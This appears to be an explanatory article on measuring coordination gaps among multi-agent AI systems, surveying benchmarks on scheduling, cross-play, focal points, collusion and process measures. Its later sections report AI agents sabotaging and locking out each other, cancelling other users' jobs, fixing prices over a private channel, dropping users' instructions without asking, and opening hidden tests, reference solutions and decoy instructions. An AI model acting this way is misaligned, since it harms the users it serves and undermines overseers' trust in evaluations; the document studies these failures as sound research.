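In the code environment, four users each want a bug fix included in a software release. Each fix must pass tests on shared machines before the deadline. The hardest scenario has one machine and 105 minutes, but the four fixes need 130 minutes, so the best plan drops the least important one. The agents know that not everything fits and that the most valuable fixes should go in. But the queue is first come, first served, so an agent that starts its own tests delays everyone behind it, like a driver joining the narrow road.

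Averaged over three scenarios, teams achieved 81% of the optimum with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while the coordinators achieved 92% and 93%. The table shows the percentage of the optimum achieved with several remedies in the hardest scenario.

| | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79 | 79 |
| Team | 65 | 55 |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38 | 44 |
| Team told the order of priority | 97 | 67 |
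| Same, and the last fix must stand down | 83 | 95 |
| Lead and team told the order, and the lead drops the last fix | 95 | 96 |

Adding a lead without guidance made both teams worse. Knowing whose fix should give way seems to have helped, but nobody had told the coordinator that either. The last three rows come from only four or five runs each, so the differences between them may be noise.

The clinic is fully booked, and urgent patients call throughout the morning. To see one of them in time, an agent must move a routine appointment and rebook the patient who loses it. A separate agent handles each caller, so a team has between 17 and 52 members. The patient explains everything in one call in half the scenarios, while in the rest the facts arrive in several calls to different agents. For example, a patient on a blood thinner asks only to move next week's test, and his daughter later mentions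 to another agent that he has started an antibiotic. Together these facts mean he needs a test today.

The table shows how often urgent patients got an appointment in time and the displaced patients got a new one.

| | One call: coordinator | One call: team | Several calls: coordinator | Several calls: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
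| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

For GPT-5.6-sol, splitting the facts across calls increased the gap from 4 points to almost 36. Opus 5's gap hardly changed, so missing information was probably not its main problem. For 80% of the patients its teams failed to book when the facts were split, an agent had every relevant fact by the end of the morning. Opus 5's agents often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

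Messages did not help much here. Silent teams did at least as well as communicating teams with every model except GPT-5.6-terra. Opus 5's silent teams succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for its communicating teams on the same runs. The silent agents could still communicate by reading each other's notes on patients' records.

The communicating teams outperformed their coordinators after their agents received three added instructions: not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending a call. With Opus 5, the teams' success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. With Sonnet 5, it rose from 65.3% to 91.8%, compared with 74.2% for the coordinator. The coordinators did not get the instructions, so the comparison again favours the teams.

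In group orders, agents fill a shared food basket or arrange a shared booking, and one user makes a special request. In one scenario, four colleagues have $92 for dinner. Darius, who has coeliac disease, asks for two cheap gluten-free side dishes so that the others can eat properly. An order that respects his request costs $91.90. The coordinator honoured the request 88% of the time with Opus 5 and 75% with Sonnet 5. Communicating teams did so 44% and 37% of the time, respectively, and silent teams rarely did.

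This score measures whether one user's request was met, not the total benefit to the group. An order that satisfied Darius and disappointed everyone else would still count as a success. The difference between 88% and 44% is therefore a large loss for the person who asked, but not a coordination gap in the usual sense.

Many of the failures were due to timing. In at least 94% of completed runs, the request had been sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it in only 47% to 67%. A message didn't arrive until the recipient finished its current turn, and by then the agent had often placed the order.

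The researchers reran failed orders with a check that blocked payment until the agent had read all its messages. Opus 5 then completed 73% of them, and Sonnet 5 completed 62%. Without the check, they completed 46% and 30% on a rerun, so the check itself probably added about 30 percentage points. Allowing only a lead to pay did no better than a plain rerun.

The paper doesn't calculate an equilibrium for any environment, so it doesn't show how much of the loss is unavoidable when agents are self-interested. But agents that don't read their messages, or don't act on information they have about a patient's needs, aren't serving their own users well, so much of the gap seems to come from ordinary mistakes.

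### Excess cost in calendars

A task can also look complete even though the group incurred a higher cost than necessary. The benchmark *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, May 2026) measures this for agents that schedule meetings. Each of five agents manages a private calendar with 16 slots. Five meetings arrive one at a time, each with three participants, and the agents may have to move existing errands or meetings to make room, with a cost for every move. A solver with access to all the calendars finds the schedule with the lowest possible cost. An agent's excess cost is the cost it incurred minus its share of the cost of that schedule.

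The next table gives some results for tasks in which moving an errand costs between 1 and 3. The last two rows are for simple programs. In one, the participants send the organiser their cost for every slot. In the other, they say only whether a proposed slot is possible.

| | Meetings booked | Average excess cost | Messages per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 0.38 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 0.43 | 3.5 |
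| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.24 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 77% | 1.49 | 3.4 |
| Program that shares all costs | 100% | 0.32 | 2.0 |
| Program that shares only yes or no | 63% | 3.64 | 7.3 |

Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.4 Mini booked the same share of meetings, but GPT-5.4 Mini's excess cost was six times as high. Zou and colleagues report that agents could book every meeting they were assigned and still incur a higher cost than necessary. The program that shares all costs also did this, partly because it never moves an earlier meeting to make room for a new one.

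Sending more messages didn't reliably reduce the cost. Their content seems to matter more. GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own costs or constraints in 6.3% of its messages, compared with 29.2% for the other models, so its partners had little information to help them choose a low-cost slot.

Unbooked meetings make the results harder to compare. An unbooked meeting adds nothing to a schedule's cost, so the main measure compares the agents only with the best schedule for the meetings they did book. Llama 4 Maverick's low excess cost therefore does not reflect the 23% of meetings it failed to book. A second version of the measure adds a penalty for each missed meeting, based on the difference between the worst and best complete schedules.

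The researchers calculate the excess cost separately for each agent and count negative values as zero, so it also isn't quite a coordination gap. Suppose two schedules both have the minimum total cost, but the first makes Ann move an errand and the second makes Ben move one. If the solver picks the first and the agents pick the second, Ben has an excess cost of 1 and Ann has 0. The average is positive even though the group's total cost is the minimum. To measure the group's loss, a researcher would have to add up all the agents' costs before subtracting the optimum.

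Poor play accounts for only part of the excess. The solver plans all five meetings together, while the agents have to place each one without knowing what comes next. Their instructions also barred them from revealing their cost functions and allowed them to describe difficulty only in words. Some of the excess therefore comes from keeping calendars private, and a team that followed its instructions perfectly might still not reach zero.

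## Measuring agents that meet for the first time

Two agents with the same reward function can each achieve optimal reward with familiar partners and still fail with each other. This can happen whenever a task has more than one optimal joint policy. For example, traffic flows equally well if everyone drives on the left or everyone drives on the right, but not if some people do each. Testing a team only with its own members can't reveal this problem.

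### Self-play and cross-play

A self-play score measures agents with the partners they trained with, or with copies of themselves. A cross-play score measures them with partners from an independent source, such as another developer or another run of the same training process. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, put both kinds of score in a square matrix. The cell in row i and column j holds the average reward when agent i plays the first role and agent j plays the second. With S independently produced joint policies:

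self-play score (SP) = average of the S cells on the diagonal

cross-play score (XP) = average of the S(S − 1) cells off the diagonal

cross-play gap = SP − XP

If J* is the optimum for agents who can agree on a joint policy in advance, the total shortfall among strangers is

J* − XP = (J* − SP) + (SP − XP)

Familiar partners already fall short of the optimal reward by J* − SP, and partners meeting for the first time lose a further SP − XP. Zero-shot coordination is the task of working with a partner without having practiced together.

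### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two agents each pull one of ten levers, at the same time and without communicating. They receive a reward only if both pull the same lever. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The levers are otherwise identical.

Agents that train together settle on one of the 1-point levers and earn 1 every time. Agents from another training run do the same, but probably with a different lever. When agents from the two runs are paired, they match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average, whereas they would earn 0.9 if both always pulled the 0.9 lever.

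| Policy | Self-play | Cross-play | Shortfall from 1 in cross-play | Shortfall from 0.9 in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle on a 1-point lever in training | 1 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Always pull the 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

For strangers, the right optimum is 0.9. An optimum of 1 assumes that the agents agreed on a lever beforehand, as the decentralised optimum does. Without an agreement, nothing distinguishes one 1-point lever from another, so two developers who both aim for 1 can only choose among the nine at random. Suppose each agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability q and otherwise pulls a random 1-point lever. They earn

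0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9

on average, which is 0.11 when q is 0, 0.9 when q is 1, and never above 0.9 in between. The distinctive lever would remain the best choice as long as it paid more than 1/9.

Self-play ranks the two policies in the wrong order, and training that rewards only self-play will never produce a policy that pulls the 0.9-point lever. Hu and colleagues proposed other-play, a training method that shuffles the interchangeable parts of the task separately for each agent, so an agent can't rely on its partner to pull any particular 1-point lever.

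The method was also tested on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Agents from ordinary self-play training scored 23.97 with their own partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs. In one pair, an agent hinted at a colour to make its partner discard a card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play a different one. With shuffled colours and an additional training task, agents scored 24.06 with their own partners and 22.07 with agents from other runs. The self-play scores are almost identical, so they don't show which agents play well with unfamiliar partners.

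### Strangers who share a culture

Real levers also have positions and labels, so two people who need to match might both choose the leftmost one, which game theorists call a focal point. If strangers would match this way more than 90% of the time on a lever that pays 1, they would average more than the 0.9 lever pays, so the optimum for them is above 0.9.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models find focal points, using multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Its coordination index is the chance that two players picked at random give the same answer. If six of ten players choose one option and four choose another, the index is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3)/(10 × 9), or 47%. The index equals the cross-play score in a game where players get a reward of 1 for matching and 0 otherwise.

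The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer sometimes depended on culture. More reasoning didn't help. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their index to the human level or above. Models from the same family also agreed more often than mixed groups, so how much agents have in common when they first meet depends partly on who built them.

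### Cats, dogs and a light

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (November 2026) tested language models on small games that each isolate one difficulty, such as breaking a tie or falling back on a safe option. They used two kinds of agent. A *text agent* reads a description of the game and chooses each action during play. A *code agent* reads the description once and writes a program for both roles, which then plays without help from the model. The researchers told both kinds of agent in the prompt that they would meet independent partners.

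In the game they studied most closely, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side of a wall, leave it off, or remove the wall, which reduces the reward by 5. The pair gets 10 for a correct guess and -10 for a wrong one. Either player can also end the game for a reward of 1 or less.

The players earn 10 if they both take "light on" to mean cat or both take it to mean dog. Strangers who are equally likely to agree or disagree on the meaning earn 0 on average. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5, so 5 is the optimum for strangers who have no reason to expect the same convention.

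Five models each wrote six programs. The table shows their average scores and, in the last row, how often a game ended with a reward of 0 or less.

| Model | Program with itself | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
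| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Failed games | 0% | 37% | 51% |

A pair can average more than 5 only by using the light as a signal, so the high self-play scores show that the programs rely on signals a new partner may not share. Scores fell by an average of 7.3 points when two programs by the same model were paired, and by another 2.9 when the programs came from different models. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each wrote compatible programs nearly every time, so almost all of their loss came from being paired with other models' programs. The other three models often wrote programs that were incompatible even with others by the same model. These comparisons rest on only three pairs per model.

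Two separately written Gemini programs earn a reward of 10 without any agreement, so 5 is too low an optimum for them. Before choosing the optimum, a researcher therefore has to specify which strangers an agent is likely to meet.

Many programs put the animals and the light's two states in order, then paired them. Some put "cat" and "on" first, so "on" meant cat, while others treated the light as a 0 or a 1, so "off" meant cat. Either rule can fail even if everyone adopts it, because the alphabetical order of the animals reverses in German (*Hund* comes before *Katze*).

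Text agents sometimes failed even when paired with copies of themselves. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 and failed in 53% of games, while GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 and failed in 9%. In one game between different models, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that any convention would be arbitrary but still turned on the light to signal a cat, and GPT-5.2 decided that the light's natural meaning was dog.

A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions fixed most of this. Both text agents then earned exactly 5 in every game, and the scores of programs by different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46. The same instruction lowered scores in a similar game with ten rounds, where partners have time to establish a convention. GPT-5.2 had averaged 83 there and Grok 96, but with the instruction both took the safe option every round and earned 50.

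Newer models were not consistently better. At the highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time, Grok 4.5 49%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 11%.

### Two teams with the same average

Suppose one team earns 8 in every episode and another earns 10 in 80% of episodes and nothing in the rest. Both average 8, but only the second team ever fails completely. Hayler and colleagues therefore also report a *coordination failure rate*, the share of episodes in which the reward is at or below a threshold fixed for each game. With a threshold of 0, the first team's failure rate is 0% and the second's is 20%.

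In their results for a card game with a safe option worth 8, text agents running Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 7.80 and failed 21% of the time. When instructed to avoid arbitrary conventions, they averaged 7.78 and failed 3% of the time. The average rewards alone would not reveal this drop in failures.

The failure rate depends on the threshold and counts all failures equally. In another game, two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long, which carries a penalty of 1,000. Grok's agents failed 14% of the time without the instruction and 30% of the time with it, but their average reward rose from −150 to −16. No bridge can have collapsed in the 50 episodes with the instruction, since a single collapse would have pulled the average below −20. The agents failed in those episodes because they got stuck waiting for each other. It seems best to report the average reward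 in failed episodes alongside the failure rate.

One set of failure rates in the paper also looks like a copying error. For pairs of programs by the same model in the cat-and-dog game, it lists identical rates with and without the instruction. Claude Opus 4.5's listed failure rate with the instruction is 83% and its average is exactly 5, but with that many failures the average could not exceed 1.7.

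### Agents that test and revise their programs

Later the same month, a group that included some of the same researchers got much better results. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave newer models two hours to write a program, test it in self-play and revise it. Each run started afresh with a differently worded prompt. Their tasks included Overcooked V2, in which two cooks share a kitchen. These are averages over its six standard layouts, calculated from the paper's results:

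| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play training | 171 | −17 | 188 |
| Other-play | 142 | 15 | 127 |
| Training with a varied population of partners (MEP) | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89 | 66 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 | 9 |

Programs written by the two strongest models scored only about 5% lower when paired with a program from another run than in self-play. Programs by different models also worked well together, and they beat the best earlier method's cross-play score on every layout.

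MEP has no cross-play gap because its agents can barely cook even with familiar partners. A small gap is therefore a good result only if the cross-play score is high.

Chirra and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to older models and to programs written in one attempt. The tasks may also matter, since cooks can watch each other and adjust during an episode, whereas Alice and Bob get one chance. The new study did not include the cat-and-dog game, so it doesn't show whether its agents would remove the wall.

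Memory of the benchmark is another possible explanation, but probably not the main one. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six layouts, and the agents also did well on two new ones. On one of these, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 90 with familiar partners and 31 with strangers, while GPT-6 Astra scored 74 and 66.

When the researchers asked for the highest self-play score instead, stronger models scored higher in self-play but had larger cross-play gaps. The gap therefore depends heavily on the instructions as well as the model, so a report of it should include the objective the agents received.

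### Building the matrix

To measure a cross-play gap, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Decide which strangers the agents may meet, then fix the optimum and the threshold for a severe failure.
2. Produce several agents independently, and set aside any that can't do the task with their own partners. Report how many this removes.
3. Play every agent with every other, in both roles, and fill in the matrix.
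4. Report the average on the diagonal, the average off the diagonal, and the rate of severe failures for each.
5. Repeat the test while varying only the random seed, only the prompt, and only the model.

The full matrix is worth publishing because averages can hide its pattern. Suppose programs A and B use "light on" for a cat, and C and D use it for a dog:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
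| **A** | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| **B** | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| **C** | −10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| **D** | −10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |

The self-play score is 10, the cross-play score is −3.3, and two-thirds of the pairings of different programs fail. The cross-play score is an average that no pair earns. The matrix shows two groups of programs, with perfect coordination within each group, so the remedy is to agree on a convention rather than to write better programs.

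The 12 cells off the diagonal come from only four programs, and each program affects half of them. Treating the cells as independent results would make the margin of error too small. Wolski and colleagues avoid this by using each seed in only one pairing when they calculate the margin. This requires many seeds because the average depends on which programs are paired. Pairing A with B and C with D gives an average of 10, while pairing A with C and B with D gives −10, and playing more episodes per pair wouldn't remove that difference.

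Varying the seed, prompt and model separately shows which of these differences is enough to make agents incompatible. The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when it was told in the prompt that its partner was an identical copy. Chirra and colleagues changed the prompt with every run. This makes their test more demanding, but it can't separate the effect of wording from chance.

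Some implementation details may have little effect on how well agents play with strangers. Wolski and colleagues trained agents with 22 versions of the same other-play method that differed in details such as the type of neural network. They discarded 11 versions whose agents scored too low in self-play and compared the other 11. On Yokai, a cooperative memory game, agents scored 4.89 with strangers from the same version and 4.85 with strangers from other versions. This is one method on one game, but it suggests that researchers don't always need to implement every method several times.

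Agents that score well with partners trained from different random seeds may still score poorly with other kinds of partners. One training method tested by Chirra and colleagues averaged 24.48 at Hanabi in self-play and 24.43 across seeds, but only 4.41 with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.87 with the same bot, and 20.25 when the model had a written description of those conventions.

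When partners differ in skill, that difference may cause some of the gap that appears to come from incompatible conventions. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) put one Grok 3 Mini agent in Hanabi teams with o4-mini agents. Grok averaged 14.9 in teams of its own and o4-mini averaged 11.3, while the mixed teams scored roughly in between. The weaker partners could explain the mixed teams' entire shortfall from Grok's own score, even if the agents coordinated well. Evaluators therefore need to compare a mixed team's score with both models' self-play scores.

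### Making way for an ambulance

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, tested agents with conflicting driving conventions. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. A vision model described road scenes to both, and each chose what to do. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for models without this training.

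The case study compares the mixed pair with general models, not with two models trained on the same country's rules. If the training also made the models worse at driving decisions, two American models might also fail when paired, and conflicting rules would explain only part of the 77.5%. Conflicting rules are probably the main cause, but testing each model with a copy of itself would show whether they are.

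The optimal reward for these strangers should be almost as high as for familiar partners, because both cars can observe which country they are in and could follow the local rule without agreeing in advance.

Cars from the same company can also fail to coordinate. Hayler and colleagues describe a video of two Waymo cars hesitating at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. This is a self-play failure, since the cars need different roles and identical agents in identical positions have no obvious way to decide which goes first. In the researchers' simplified version, each step reduces the reward by 1 until both agents are through. The best programs lost 5 with their own partners, while pairs of programs written by different models lost almost 22 on average.

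## What the gap says about the safety of agent systems

A large coordination gap is usually a warning. Agents that block each other's work waste money and computing time, and if they control vehicles or medical appointments, they may also harm someone's health. A small gap is weaker evidence of safety than a large gap is of danger, because it can also arise when the agents cooperate at an outsider's expense or when one agent has overpowered the rest.

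### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of multi-agent systems into three kinds, based on the agents' objectives and whether the agents are meant to cooperate.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Effect on the gap in the agents' own rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same objective fail to cooperate | Increases it |
| Conflict | Agents with different objectives fail to cooperate | Increases it |
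| Collusion | Agents cooperate where they should compete, as in a market | Reduces it |

Miscoordination, measured by how far agents fall short of the optimum, is almost the same thing as a coordination gap. Conflict, defined as any outcome that could be better for one agent without being worse for another, always has a positive gap, because the improvement would raise the total reward.

However, a positive gap doesn't always mean conflict in this sense. In the concert example, always choosing Stravinsky falls 1 short of the highest total, but neither person can gain without the other losing.

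The length of the test also matters, because a short test could give the more destructive group the smaller gap. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a benchmark in which groups of language models share a resource such as a fishing lake. In the first few rounds, agents that overfish catch more than agents that hold back. Over the full test, even the best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time in results from 2024.

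Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems grow more capable, while conflict and collusion may get worse. If they are right, the gap is best at detecting miscoordination, the kind of failure most likely to fade.

### Sellers that agree on a price

In August 2026, Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a simulated market. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

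Such an agreement can open or close a gap, depending on whose reward counts. Suppose the wholesale price is 10 and buyers take 30 − p units at a price of p. The buyers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay.

| Price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Total | Gap for sellers alone | Gap for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 15 | 75 | 112.5 | 187.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
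| 20 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 0 | 50 |

Full competition drives the price down to 10. If only the sellers' profits count, competing looks like a complete failure of coordination, while fixing the price at 20 looks like perfect coordination. If the buyers' interests count too, competing scores better than fixing the price.

The gap can miss harm to buyers even when it includes everyone's reward. If buyers needed the same quantity at any price, a higher price would move money from buyers to sellers without changing the total, so the gap for everyone would be zero at every price. A researcher studying a market should therefore report the buyers' result separately.

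How far prices stay above cost is a better sign of collusion than whether they match, because sellers with equal costs who compete fully also end up charging the same price.

### Agents that work against their own team

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses "collusion" differently, to mean that a few members of a cooperative team pursue their own goal at the team's expense. The agents divide up work such as classroom tasks or transfers of hospital patients, and the researchers know the reward for every combination of choices. A group of two or more agents counts as collusive if its choices leave the team's reward at least some amount Δ below the optimum. Since real teams rarely reach the optimum, in practice the researchers compare the team's reward with what the same system earns without collusion.

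This kind of collusion makes the coordination gap larger. But the size of the loss doesn't show whether it was intentional, since two honest agents who misunderstand the task could reduce the team's reward just as much. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also have a language model assess the agents' conversations.

In one test, researchers gave two agents a secret channel but did not suggest misusing it. Most of the 19 models showed some tendency to collude. In other cases, agents planned to collude but often took harmless actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Detecting such a plan requires reading the agents' messages as well as measuring the reward, but someone who read only the messages would overestimate the damage.

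A team can also contain one dishonest member. In another experiment by Anthropic, an agent chose between routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the lies, but nobody told it that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A test with four honest scouts would presumably have shown a much smaller difference.

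Making agents more suspicious of everyone isn't a safe remedy, because groups in hidden-profile tests fail partly by giving too little weight to what only one member knows.

### Many agents making the same mistake

Copies of a model in similar situations tend to act alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a software project, 18 chose the same name for their code branch. Duplicate names are a nuisance, but the same tendency can overload a shared system.

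Anthropic also asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. The incentive resembles the one on the narrow road, because an agent that asks less often loses its place to agents that keep asking.

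Those figures alone don't determine the coordination gap. If the system could never have handled more than 117 jobs, the agents used all of its capacity, and a gap based on accepted jobs would be zero. The wasted requests widen the gap only if the reward includes a penalty for each request, or if the volume of requests kept the system from accepting more jobs.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents could communicate, yet they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, and their total reward fell sharply. A gap averaged over the whole game would include this loss but would not show that it came all at once. In the version of the dilemma described at the start, each defection reduces the pair's total by 1, so two agents who each defect in two rounds out of ten earn 36 out of 40 whether they defect together or separately.

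Whether agents fail at the same time matters more when a system can absorb a few failures but not many. Suppose ten agents each fail in one run out of ten. On average, one agent fails per run, whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, more than half of the agents fail together in only about one run in 6,800. If the agents always fail together, this happens in one run in ten. The difference would appear in a coordination failure rate but not in an average loss.

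Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less uniformly, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on the same model. However, different models' conventions may clash, as in the cat-and-dog game, so a team's designer may have to accept a somewhat larger average gap to get fewer simultaneous failures.

### Three instructions that cannot all be met

Sometimes no joint policy can satisfy every user. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one program and told each to convert it to a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, the agents came to assume that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other's work. This happened with every model tested. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by shutting the others out.

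Suppose each user gets a reward of 1 if the program ends up in the language they asked for. At most one user can be satisfied, so the optimum is 1.

| How the conflict ends | Total reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| One agent locks out the others and finishes | 1 | 0 |
| The agents agree on one language and finish | 1 | 0 |
| All three stop and ask a human | 0 | 1 |
| The agents keep undoing each other's work | 0 | 1 |

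The gap does not distinguish a forced lockout from an agreement, or stopping to ask for help from endless sabotage. Training agents to close it would give them no reason to prefer agreement over force, and would discourage them from asking a human. The overnight computing jobs raised a similar problem, since runs in which agents cancelled other users' jobs tended to score higher. Even Hammond and colleagues' definition of conflict would not cover the lockout here, because no other outcome helps one user without hurting another. To separate these outcomes, the reward would have to include the damage done along the way, or the researcher would have to report how each conflict ended.

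Anthropic reported how the runs ended, with 120 runs per model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, which required all the agents to agree to a resolution. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, and dozens were still unresolved when time ran out. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

Agents can also reach a truce after one of them has used force. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked out the others, then undid the lockout before they reached an agreement. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents held a contest over which language made the program run best. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and the others eventually gave way. This is better than sabotage, but the agents abandoned two users' instructions without asking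 them. Stopping to ask a human might have served those users better, although it would have scored 0.

### Judging results or behaviour

An outcome measure, such as the coordination gap, scores what a team achieved. A process measure describes how the team worked, for example by counting messages or tracking who edited which file.

Outcome measures record what people wanted from the system, and behaviour that looks cooperative may not help achieve it. But teams with the same result can behave very differently. Process measures capture those differences, which is particularly useful when every team scores close to zero or close to the maximum.

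Anthropic's attempt to have agents build a fantasy game illustrates both points. Groups of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours, and every game was bad, so judging the models by the games alone would have missed clear differences in coordination that appeared in the record of their work. In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but only a small share made it into the game. Most of the changes proposed by agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview were included.

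These agents avoided clashes mainly by keeping to their own files, though the result looks like good coordination. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. A researcher who tracked only accepted changes would have rewarded agents for working separately, which did not produce a better game.

### How much of the work mattered

One process measure is the share of a team's actions that helped it succeed. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated this for teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game, where agents with different skills gather materials, make equipment and fight. A language model marks the actions that completed the task, then works backwards one round at a time, marking every earlier action that helped make a marked one possible. The score is the number of marked actions divided by the total number of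 actions. A failed task scores 0.

| Model | Tasks completed | Useful share, all tasks | Useful share, completed tasks | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.320 | 0.609 | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.294 | 0.653 | 26.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.206 | 0.571 | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.125 | about 0.63 | 7.5 |

(The last figure for DeepSeek comes from dividing its score on all tasks by its success rate.)

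Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of actions contributed to success, even with the best model. Much of that shortfall comes from scoring failed tasks as 0, so the overall score mostly reflects the success rate. In the tasks that teams completed, roughly 60% of actions were useful.

On completed tasks alone, Haiku and DeepSeek both score higher than Gemini. DeepSeek does so perhaps because it completed only the easier tasks. Haiku's lead also depends on which model is the judge. GPT-4.1 produced the scores in the table, and a person who checked 84 of its decisions agreed with 69 of them. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the published averages imply that Gemini leads Haiku, with useful shares of about 0.65 and 0.54.

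Even a perfectly accurate share would be a poor measure of safety, because a check that finds nothing wrong may count as wasted effort, and locking out a rival counts as useful if it helps finish the task.

### Messages, files and hidden tests

In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded 1,902 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents wrote small programs. They turned each run into a network that links agents to each other through messages and to files through reads and writes. Each link has a time, a size and a token count.

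In one set-up, teams of two, four and eight agents passed all the tests in all ten runs, so none of them had a gap. But the average number of messages rose from 6.1 with two agents to 28.5 with four and 71.3 with eight. If messages cost money, the larger teams were worse, but the test results alone would not show it.

Counting messages would have been misleading in another task, an invoice calculation with eight steps. Teams of two and four agents succeeded nine times out of ten. Teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed every time, although they sent more messages than the teams of four. Under the specification, the agent calculating tax had to pass on unrounded figures, and the agent formatting the invoices had to round once at the end. One agent had both instructions in the smaller teams, but in the teams of eight they were split between two agents, and neither was responsible for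 making them fit. All ten of these larger teams discussed rounding without settling it. The test results revealed the failure, and the network showed that it arose between two agents' steps, but finding the cause also required the specification and the transcripts.

The records also showed behaviour that could make a gap meaningless. Nobody had told the agents to look for the hidden tests that would grade their work, but they opened these tests in 234 runs and a reference solution in 77. Destefanis and Aste then replaced the hidden material with marked decoys and ran teams of eight agents another 244 times. An agent opened the decoy test file in 80% of these runs and a decoy of another agent's private instructions in 66%.

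No instruction forbade copying the answers, but a team that does so can get a perfect score without coordinating. Destefanis and Aste found that their main conclusions held when they excluded the affected runs, but a researcher who recorded only the scores could not have made that check.

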